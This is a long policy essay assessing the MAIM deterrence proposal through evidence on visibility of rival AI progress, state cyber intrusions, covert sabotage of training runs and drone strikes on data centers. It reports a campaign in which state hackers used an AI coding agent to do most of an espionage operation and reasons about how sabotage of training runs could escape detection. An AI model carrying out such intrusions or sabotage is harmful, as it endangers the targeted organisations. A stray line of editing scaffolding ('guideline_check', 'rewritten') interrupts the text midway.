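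This is a good defence of MAIM as advice, since abandoning the proposal wouldn't make any laboratory easier to see, but it doesn't support the claim that MAIM already describes the world. If governments can't tell when a rival is getting close, the mutual deterrence that the original paper described isn't working, whatever the cause. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that poor visibility would plausibly drive states towards early or miscalculated escalation.

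### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its results were close to those of OpenAI's o1. The release alarmed the technology industry and investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers. The publication inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research and so had given no warning.

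DeepSeek had published most of the relevant information weeks before the panic. In November 2024 it released a preview of the reasoning model and claimed results comparable to those of an early version of o1. In late December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with the weights and a technical report. In the report, DeepSeek put the final training of V3 at about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It also said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people later missed that qualification.

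R1's capability and cost were both surprising, but the cost mattered more. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when the best publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at launch, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model released six months earlier, had been only 71 days behind. R1 was therefore no closer to the frontier than earlier open-weight models had been, though few people expected a Chinese company to get there with so little hardware. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge its capability more harshly, writing that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

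Arnold treats R1 as an example of the proxy problem, which is fair, but R1 is weaker evidence of an intelligence failure. Officials were surprised, but analysts may have warned them in classified reports or been ignored. For MAIM, it matters little whether analysts gave a warning, because the leaders who would have to order sabotage still didn't know what a rival had built, even though much of the information was public. But R1's developer was catching up, and missing that is less serious for a government than missing a leading developer's start of an intelligence recursion.

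Moonshot, another Chinese developer, drew a similar reaction in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that people in Silicon Valley were alarmed and that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when it came out.

### What hardware reveals about a model

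*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed data about model training that AI companies rarely share. It followed a similar disclosure by OpenAI, to which Kaplan was responding. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Within hours, 机器之心 published a detailed account in Chinese, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It adds a statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that outsiders often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models.

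Outside observers can misjudge how much computation went into training a model. In March 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, a correction that Willison (2025) quoted. Estimates for other companies' models can be just as uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that outside estimates of one xAI training run ranged from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, a tenfold difference.

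"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He had previously guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, but lowered that to about 25,000 H100s after the disclosure.

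A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small share of the computing capacity of the data centers that satellites can find. At 40% of peak speed, it would occupy about 15,000 H100s for a hundred days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 30,000 with 16-bit arithmetic. The Stargate campus at Abilene, which has about a million H100-equivalents, could handle dozens of these runs at once or one far larger run, or it could be used entirely to answer customers' questions.

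A rough formula shows what an observer is missing:

effective training compute = computing power on site × share used for the run × duration × algorithmic efficiency.

Satellite images help with the first term, but the share is much harder to estimate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $70 million and $150 million, or around 1% of that. Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to see from outside. Nesov guesses that methods introduced during 2026 made each operation about three times as useful. If that is right, a rival that counted every chip correctly but missed those methods would underestimate effective compute by a factor of about three.

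A government that overestimates the compute behind a model can make either of Arnold's errors. It may dismiss a modest site as harmless because it believes frontier models need more hardware than they do. It may also see a huge campus and expect a much stronger model than the owner has trained. backslashN worried about the first error and thought the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a similar model would still need about 10²⁶ after a threefold gain in efficiency.

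According to 机器之心, Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and further training. A government that counts chips can therefore still tell which rivals have enough hardware for a large automated research effort, but it can't tell from outside which of them has started one.

### Whether inside information would settle it

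Better access would help only partly, because developers themselves disagree about which number best captures progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan objects that this number doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. The OpenAI models below show the problem, using capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

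| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A spy who stole only the loss figures would wrongly conclude that GPT-4.5 was the strongest of the four models and that o1 was no better than GPT-4o.

Pretraining loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan worries that developers subject to a limit could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how they reduce the learning rate at the end of training. A state that wanted to look less advanced to foreign spies could do the same. Making the finished model look weaker is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about its results.

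Measures of the speed of progress also conflict. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group, that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, and researchers have not agreed on why. An agency with both sets of figures could still be unsure how quickly OpenAI was progressing.

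### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese open-weight models trailed the best public American ones by a few months in late 2026. On 3 December, Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka measures the age of the matching score, so the gap grows by a day each day. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date gives a gap of about 52 days.

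Other measures give larger gaps. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A government worried about cyberattacks should give that result more weight than a general average. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using one fixed set of tests across several years, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed.

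All these gaps are small compared with the difference in hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The United States therefore received about seven times as much computing power as China, but its published models were only two to seven months ahead. Anyone estimating the lead from the hardware would probably have expected it to be much larger.

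American analysts can download the Chinese models, run them on their own machines, test them for as long as they like and retrain them to look for abilities that the developer has suppressed. Epoch AI openly ran one such test, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. An intelligence agency could run similar tests in secret, without needing spies in Beijing. Chinese analysts who want to test a closed American model have to use the company's service, where the company can watch what they do, block certain requests or close the account.

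Published weights may understate what a company knows how to build. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before release. The weights also reveal little about the next model. Washington has to watch several companies, too. DeepSeek surprised it in 2025, but by late 2026 Moonshot had the best general open-weight model and Z.ai had the best one for cybersecurity.

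### Unreleased American models

Raschka compares only public models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Kaplan's data show that Anthropic did. According to 机器之心, the company had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's capability index. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, scored 179.4 when it came out on 9 November. Anthropic therefore had a better model six to ten weeks before the public could use Fable 5.2, which is almost as long as the measured Chinese lag.

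The November model scored 186.3, and Anthropic was already using it internally. It scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gain than the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. That model had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, but Anthropic had no capability score for the unreleased model. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so adding Anthropic's private lead to Raschka's figure would not give the true gap.

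Outsiders know about these models because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledged in September that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Anthropic proposed to regularly publish figures, including the share of its research that AI performs, and to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff. By November, METR had investigated the company from inside, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states that the public received a redacted report.

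The lack of public information about unreleased models is the most damaging gap in visibility for MAIM. A developer would probably begin an intelligence recursion with its best internal model, and it would not need to release that model first. The August model became public knowledge four months later, in December, and a recursion might take only months to produce superintelligence. MIRI calls MAIM's red lines "unclear and unmonitorable", and they are unmonitorable for an outsider relying on public information. Beijing would need an informant inside an American company or access to its networks to learn what its unreleased models can do before the company announces it.

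## State-linked cyber intrusions: spying, pre-positioning and sabotage

A government that wants to know what a rival's unreleased models can do needs access to the rival's networks, and it could later use the same access for sabotage. Between 2024 and 2026, American agencies and companies attributed a series of intrusions to China, and China made similar accusations against the United States. Few of the intrusions targeted AI developers, but the cases show how far state hackers can get and what they do once inside.

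Espionage takes information and leaves the network working, while sabotage damages the network. Pre-positioning falls between the two. Intruders gain lasting, hidden access so they can disrupt the network later. Someone with an administrator's password could do any of the three, so investigators have to infer the purpose from which networks the intruders chose and how they behaved there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) leaves pre-positioning off its escalation ladder, which goes straight from espionage to covert sabotage. The omission is significant because pre-positioning is the most aggressive conduct for which these cases provide good evidence.

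### Espionage

The largest spying case was Salt Typhoon, security companies' name for a group of Chinese state hackers. In August 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners that the hackers had broken into the large routers that carry telecommunications companies' traffic, and had often altered the routers' software to stay unnoticed (CISA, 2025). They also had lasting access to government, transport, hotel and defence networks. According to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025), the FBI counted more than 200 American companies among the targets of the campaign, which reached 80 countries. The NSA linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence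 agency.

The agencies described a spying operation rather than a disruptive one. It counts as espionage because of how the hackers behaved, since an intruder who controls a major router could also cut off traffic. The agencies didn't single out AI developers as a targeted sector, but hackers inside telephone networks could learn about AI projects from people who discuss them over those networks.

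OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a more direct attempt on an AI developer in 2024. Hackers posing as ChatGPT users with a technical problem emailed some OpenAI employees a file that would have given the hackers control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI learned of this from an outside source in May and disclosed it in October. It found that its filters had already stopped the messages to company accounts, and said the attempts had failed. The hackers had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover.

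OpenAI called the group a suspected China-based adversary but did not say that the Chinese government directed it. The group's earlier targets were mainly political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. An intelligence service might well choose such targets, but that is only circumstantial evidence of state direction. The hackers tried to break into employees' devices, which belongs on the lowest step of the MAIM ladder, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they failed.

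Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which hackers used AI as a tool rather than targeting it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it mapped an operation against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got into a small number of the targets and took private data, but Anthropic did not mention any disruption to the targets' systems. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public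 information as secret.

If AI can do most of the work of an intrusion, a state can attempt many more intrusions with the same staff. But this group depended on a model run by Anthropic, an American company, which noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A state planning to sabotage Anthropic would probably avoid using the company's own service, because that would leave a record of its preparations there.

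By September 2026, Google had found that China-linked groups were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This gave them the victims' computing power and made their activity harder for outsiders to monitor. Defenders therefore can't count on an AI company to notice the next campaign, although stealing computing power in this way doesn't amount to an attack on an AI project.

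Other hackers targeted people who work on AI policy. In October 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reported an email-security company's finding that a China-aligned group had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the login details of AI policy experts. Access to those accounts would probably reveal more about the US government's plans for AI than about how any model works.

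source title if present, and there is none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The most serious breach of the year came to light on 4 December. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), American officials told the New York Times they suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several government agencies. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks on many organisations, to help them reach sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use.

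### How well AI developers can keep states out

Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories have lax security, though they don't cite a test of any particular one. They say that fixing the weakness would take a lot of time and effort, and that a developer that made the effort would fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to expect the weakness to last.

The public evidence is thin. OpenAI stopped one fairly ordinary phishing campaign, which is much less than a determined intelligence service could attempt. The breaches at the CIA and FBI are more informative, even though neither agency builds frontier models. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* connected them to warnings that leading AI laboratories remain exposed to state espionage. The connection is reasonable. AI companies sell access to their products over the internet and often rent data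 centers from other companies, so they probably have more points of entry than a spy agency and less experience guarding them. If Chinese hackers can get into sensitive networks at the CIA, they can probably get into those of at least one AI developer.

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without breaking in, by training their own models on the American models' answers, though this gives them no means of sabotage. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports US agencies' allegations of such training.

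Tampering with a training run is also much harder than reading a company's messages or copying files from someone who has them. A saboteur has to change data, code or machinery that engineers watch closely, and has to understand the project well enough to do significant damage. None of the espionage cases involved a confirmed intrusion into the systems that train a frontier model, so none directly supports the vulnerability premise. They do make such an intrusion more plausible, because the intruders repeatedly got into well-defended organisations.

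### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence that a state prepares disruptive cyberattacks long in advance concerns Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group. In February 2024, American agencies published CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The American agencies confirmed that the hackers had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. They judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis or war.

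That judgement rested on what the hackers did. They collected passwords and explored the networks, then did little except return over months or years to check that their access still worked, whereas one would expect a spy to copy documents. In some networks they had been present for at least five years. Some victims were small organisations, valuable mainly because they served larger organisations or important places. The NSA (2024) said that China "has already compromised these systems" and that the group's access could allow it to disrupt several kinds of infrastructure.

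Data centers depend on the same electricity, water and communications networks. The agencies said the hackers could, for example, interfere with the heating and cooling of server rooms or disrupt energy and water controls. In one confirmed case, the hackers had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. Volt Typhoon had therefore practised much of what overt sabotage of a data center's cooling or power supply would require. The agencies did not name an AI data center among the victims, and a utility's server room is tiny compared with the Stargate campus at Abilene.

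CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2024), a fact sheet for executives, said that any attack would likely come during increased geopolitical tension or military conflict with the United States and its allies. A race to superintelligence could produce either. But some of the footholds dated from early 2019 or before, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ordinary preparation for war fits their timing much better than fear of American AI does.

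The agencies did not report that Volt Typhoon had disrupted anything. The only disruption they mentioned was the US Justice Department's announced action against a network of hijacked routers, mostly in homes and small offices, which the hackers used to hide where their traffic came from.

### A warning in Geneva

Chinese officials may have acknowledged being behind Volt Typhoon at a secret meeting in December 2024. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but a former US official said most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

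The meeting with the outgoing Biden administration took place in Geneva. Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the "first-of-its-kind signal" startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group. China's foreign ministry rejected the story as a distortion of facts, according to a Global Times headline posted by one of Schneier's readers.

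If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, this case comes closest to the mechanism MAIM describes. A government let its rival know that it could damage something valuable, and it tied the threat to a policy it wanted changed. But that policy concerned Taiwan, and neither account of the meeting mentions AI. It is also unclear whether the warning affected American policy, since the officials who received it were about to leave office.

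The episode also shows why secret access is hard to use as a deterrent. A government has to reveal its access to frighten a rival, and the rival then looks for the intruders and removes them. China gave up little by hinting at Volt Typhoon, because American agencies had published their findings ten months earlier and were already helping companies search their networks.

A hidden foothold in a training cluster would be harder to use in this way. Beijing would risk losing the foothold by revealing it, but a developer that didn't know about it would have no reason to hold back. A government could instead claim a general ability to sabotage AI projects without naming a network, but its rival would have less reason to believe the claim.

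### China's accusations against the United States

In an October 2025 post, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates the country's standard time. According to the Associated Press account in Fortune, *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the ministry alleged that the NSA stole data from employees' phones in 2022 by exploiting a foreign brand's messaging service. It also alleged that in 2023 and 2024 the agency used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's networks and tried to get into an important timing system. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in the post. The US embassy did not address the allegation, and called Chinese hacking the most active and persistent threat to American government and companies.

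The ministry alleged attempted sabotage as well as spying, saying it had thwarted American attempts to "steal secrets and sabotage systems" (quoted in Security Affairs' *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority*). *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) listed what an attack on the center could cause, including network failures, power cuts, paralysed transport and failed space launches. The ministry did not claim that the NSA had stopped or changed the clock.

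If the allegation is true, the phone thefts were espionage, and the attempt on the timing system might have been preparation for disruption, which would make it a rough American counterpart to Volt Typhoon. That motive is plausible because banks, power companies and the armed forces all use the center's time signals. But the evidence is much weaker than for Volt Typhoon. The American agencies published a long technical account that other defenders could check against their own networks, while the ministry published little that others could verify.

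A second set of accusations concerns DeepSeek, and is closer to MAIM's subject because the victim develops AI. On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing R1, DeepSeek said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reported that the disruption lasted several days and that DeepSeek did not identify the attackers. Chinese state media were less cautious. According to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025), the state broadcaster CCTV traced the attack to the US, relying on the Chinese security company QAX.

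The technical details support much less than that headline. They come from XLab, QAX's research unit, as reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). From early January, attackers tried to overwhelm DeepSeek's online service with traffic, and on 28 January they also began guessing passwords on a large scale. All the password guessing came from American internet addresses, but half of those addresses were exit points of virtual private networks, which let people in any country appear to be in the United States. The computers behind the flood of traffic were mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. XLab suggested motives ranging from commercial rivalry to state-backed efforts to hold back Chinese technology, but did not settle on one.

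Nobody has shown that a government carried out the attack on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The attack would also have been a poor way to sabotage the company's AI development. It kept customers off DeepSeek's service, but a developer can train models on machines that customers never reach, and anyone could already download R1. The attackers could have been criminals or vandals, who often flood popular websites with traffic, since DeepSeek's app was then at the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

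Public evidence of Chinese hacking is far more detailed than evidence of American hacking, but that doesn't mean China hacks more. American agencies and security companies publish long reports about Chinese groups and have obvious reasons not to publish similar ones about the NSA. The ministry in Beijing has so far offered little evidence of American hacking that outsiders could verify.

### Whether a state has degraded a rival's AI training

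None of these findings, disclosures or accusations is evidence that a state has degraded a rival's AI training. Chinese state media had a strong motive to allege such sabotage against DeepSeek, but they reported only attacks on its online service and passwords. The lack of reports is evidence against sabotage only to the extent that someone would have noticed it and reported it.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of sabotage that the victim did not recognise. The worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation. These centrifuges often broke down anyway, and the engineers replaced the ones that failed. Security researchers found the worm in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Independent analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute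 it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

The unpredictability of training runs offers a saboteur similar cover. Suppose that a rival has tampered with a run with probability p, and that a run nobody has touched disappoints with probability q. If tampering always leads to a disappointing result, the chance that a disappointing run was sabotaged is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

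If sabotage spoils 1% of training runs and 20% of untouched runs disappoint anyway, the chance that a disappointing run was sabotaged is about 5%, so engineers would be right to look for an ordinary fault first. If only 2% of untouched runs disappointed, the chance would rise to about a third. Sabotage is therefore easiest to hide when developers are trying methods that often fail, as they are in most frontier research.

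This cover has limits because developers use small runs to forecast the progress of a large one and save copies of the model during training. A seriously harmful attack would often make the run depart from the forecast, even if the engineers first blamed their own code. A saboteur could reduce the risk of detection by doing less damage, but that would also delay the project less. The later stages of training are harder to forecast, so sabotage may be harder to detect there.

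A developer that discovered sabotage might also keep quiet, because disclosure would mean admitting a security failure to customers and investors. Its government might not want the attacker to learn how much it knew. Even the intrusions that became public did so only after months or years. Anthropic announced the Claude campaign about two months after detecting it, and OpenAI disclosed the phishing of its staff about five months after the tip. The first public warning about Volt Typhoon came in May 2023, more than four years after the earliest known footholds. A successful attack on a training run in 2026 could easily still be secret that December.

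The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against conspicuous sabotage, such as a cyberattack that shut a major AI data center for months. Customers would notice, as would researchers who monitor data centers' cooling fans in satellite images. It is weak evidence against quiet tampering with a single training run.

Quiet tampering would do little for deterrence, because a victim must at least suspect sabotage, even if it doesn't know who is responsible. Stuxnet could not discourage Iran's engineers while they thought their machines were just unreliable. An AI developer that blamed a disappointing model on bad data would most likely fix the data and train again.

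### From spying to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja use routine espionage to answer critics who doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a rival's AI project. They write that intelligence services "do not need much excuse" to spy on rival AI development, and that military cyber commands need little more to develop attacks on AI data centers. Preparing to disrupt a rival's technology, they argue, is part of the job even when little is at stake.

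Volt Typhoon strongly supports the claim about preparation. Chinese hackers spent years getting ready to attack water and power companies without any crisis to prompt them, and it would be odd if no Chinese unit had considered doing the same to data centers. But they kept their access for at least five years without using it to disrupt anything. Agencies can spy and prepare under standing orders, but a country's leaders would have to approve an attack on some of the most valuable companies in a rival nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing the preparation of cyberattacks on AI data centers as a "tame" technical problem, and defining thresholds and signalling intent as a "wicked" one, with no clear solution.

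Research on cyber deterrence gives more reasons for doubt. Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, describes a field short of evidence, because armed forces keep their operations secret. He cites Martin Libicki of RAND, who told Congress in 2017 that a country needs four things to deter cyberattacks:

- It can correctly identify an attacker.
- It can communicate its red lines.
- Others believe it will respond if they cross those lines.
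- It has the means to retaliate successfully.

MAIM relies on preemption, so it doesn't need all the usual conditions for deterrence. But a state that wants to deter a rival's AI project still has to communicate a limit and make others believe it will enforce it. Hacking into the rival's networks gives the state the means to do so, but the rival can't learn from the intrusion alone which AI activities would provoke an attack, or whether the hackers' government would be willing to order one.

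Soesanto also describes a series of war games at the US Defense Department, observed by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players with cyberweapons behaved very differently from one year to the next. In 2011, the team playing the United States did not respond to cyberattacks because they seemed too minor. It also held back its own cyberweapons because it assumed that using them would bring a nuclear response. A year later, the American team struck first to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. In 2013, it tried to use cyber operations to show what it could do without seeming aggressive, but the opposing team did not understand the distinction. Soesanto concedes that such games are imperfect guides to real decisions. Still, they give little support to the idea that one could predict an attack from a state's capabilities.

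Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, citing the fact that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Soesanto rejects this kind of inference unless there is evidence of why the other side held back. Volt Typhoon had already broken into American energy companies, and a state saving that access for a war would also leave the grid running.

Punishment has done little to discourage intrusions either. According to Soesanto, the United States had imposed cyber-related sanctions on nearly 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia by 2022, and none of those countries had noticeably reduced its hacking of American targets. Britain admitted in the same year that its approach did not seem to have "fundamentally altered the risk calculus for attackers". Governments have learned that they can spy on each other with few consequences.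 But none of them has tested how a nuclear power would respond to the sabotage of its leading AI project, so their long record of spying is poor evidence that they would risk such sabotage.

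## Physical attacks on data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues thought states would probably not need missile strikes to stop a rival's AI project. In 2026, though, the most direct evidence that data centers are vulnerable came from drone and missile attacks. Iran struck American-owned data centers in the Gulf, the United States struck one in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. All four governments were already at war, so the attacks are better evidence of how well data centers survive strikes than of whether an AI power would attack a rival's frontier project in peacetime.

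### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another strike landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The technology news site The Stack reported that AWS at first blamed unspecified "objects" and took nearly 36 hours to confirm the drone strikes.

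*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports AWS's statement that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused further water damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reach the servers and can instead target the outdoor cooling equipment that analysts count in satellite images.

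AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones with separate power, cooling and network connections, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the UAE region's three zones went offline, along with one in Bahrain. Several large Emirati banks and the delivery service Careem had disruptions. Zones in the same region are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. They are usually far enough apart to avoid being hit by the same fire or flood, but a country that can send drones across the Gulf to one zone can probably reach the others too.

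The disruption lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. On 30 April AWS said that neither region could yet support its customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September it said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) adds in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work in other regions by then and that AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure.

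AWS also gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain, but the March strike may not explain all of that loss. Bahrain lost one zone in March, and Iran attacked an Amazon data center there again on 21 July. In September, AWS described damage across several zones, more than it had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

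Iran's drone strikes strongly support MAIM's claim that data centers are fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues based this claim on hypersonic missiles, which are far harder to intercept than slow drones like the Shahed. But the protections Chan lists at AWS's data centers are guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are all meant for intruders on the ground, so Iran's success doesn't prove that a better protected site would have been damaged too.

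Defending a fixed site against drones is difficult even with good equipment. If defenders shoot down each incoming drone with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drones gets through is

1 − qⁿ.

If the defence stops each drone with probability q = 0.9, an attacker who sends 20 drones has an 88% chance of landing at least one. Raising q to 0.99 reduces that chance to 18%. A single hit may disable only part of a large campus, but the attacker can choose the day and try again, so the owner has to keep up the defence for as long as the site operates.

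### Whether Iran chose the sites

There is good evidence that Iran meant to hit the two Emirati sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence think tank, calls this "highly likely". It notes that Iran had been striking the Gulf fairly precisely and that its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. Stray drones would also be very unlikely to hit two buildings of the same company on the same morning. An Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies, but it did so after the strikes, so the list is better evidence of Iran's later intentions than of its plans on 1 March.

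It is less clear whether Iran deliberately hit the data center in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike, and Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) leaves open whether Iran targeted the site. Yet Iran specifically said it had chosen this site. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the strikes, said that AWS hosted American military work there. Iran had an obvious motive to present a near miss as a deliberate hit.

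AWS declined to comment on the IRGC's claim. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using these buildings. A contractor for the US Air Force said that classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, although the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

RUSI considers it largely irrelevant whether Iran's surviving leaders ordered the strikes or a junior commander acted alone. The distinction matters more for MAIM, which depends on governments examining a rival's project and deciding to stop it. If a junior commander chose the targets alone on the day after the supreme leader's death, the strikes would be poor evidence that governments do this.

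None of the motives that Iran gave concerned an American lead in AI. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs on the United States and its Gulf partners, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Gulf states had sided with Washington over China to build their AI industries, and that the US military then used commercial AI in the war, including Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS. Even on that account, Iran attacked the data centers because they were helping its enemy fight a current war, not to stop anyone from training a more capable model. None of these reports describes frontier training at the sites.

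### Later strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

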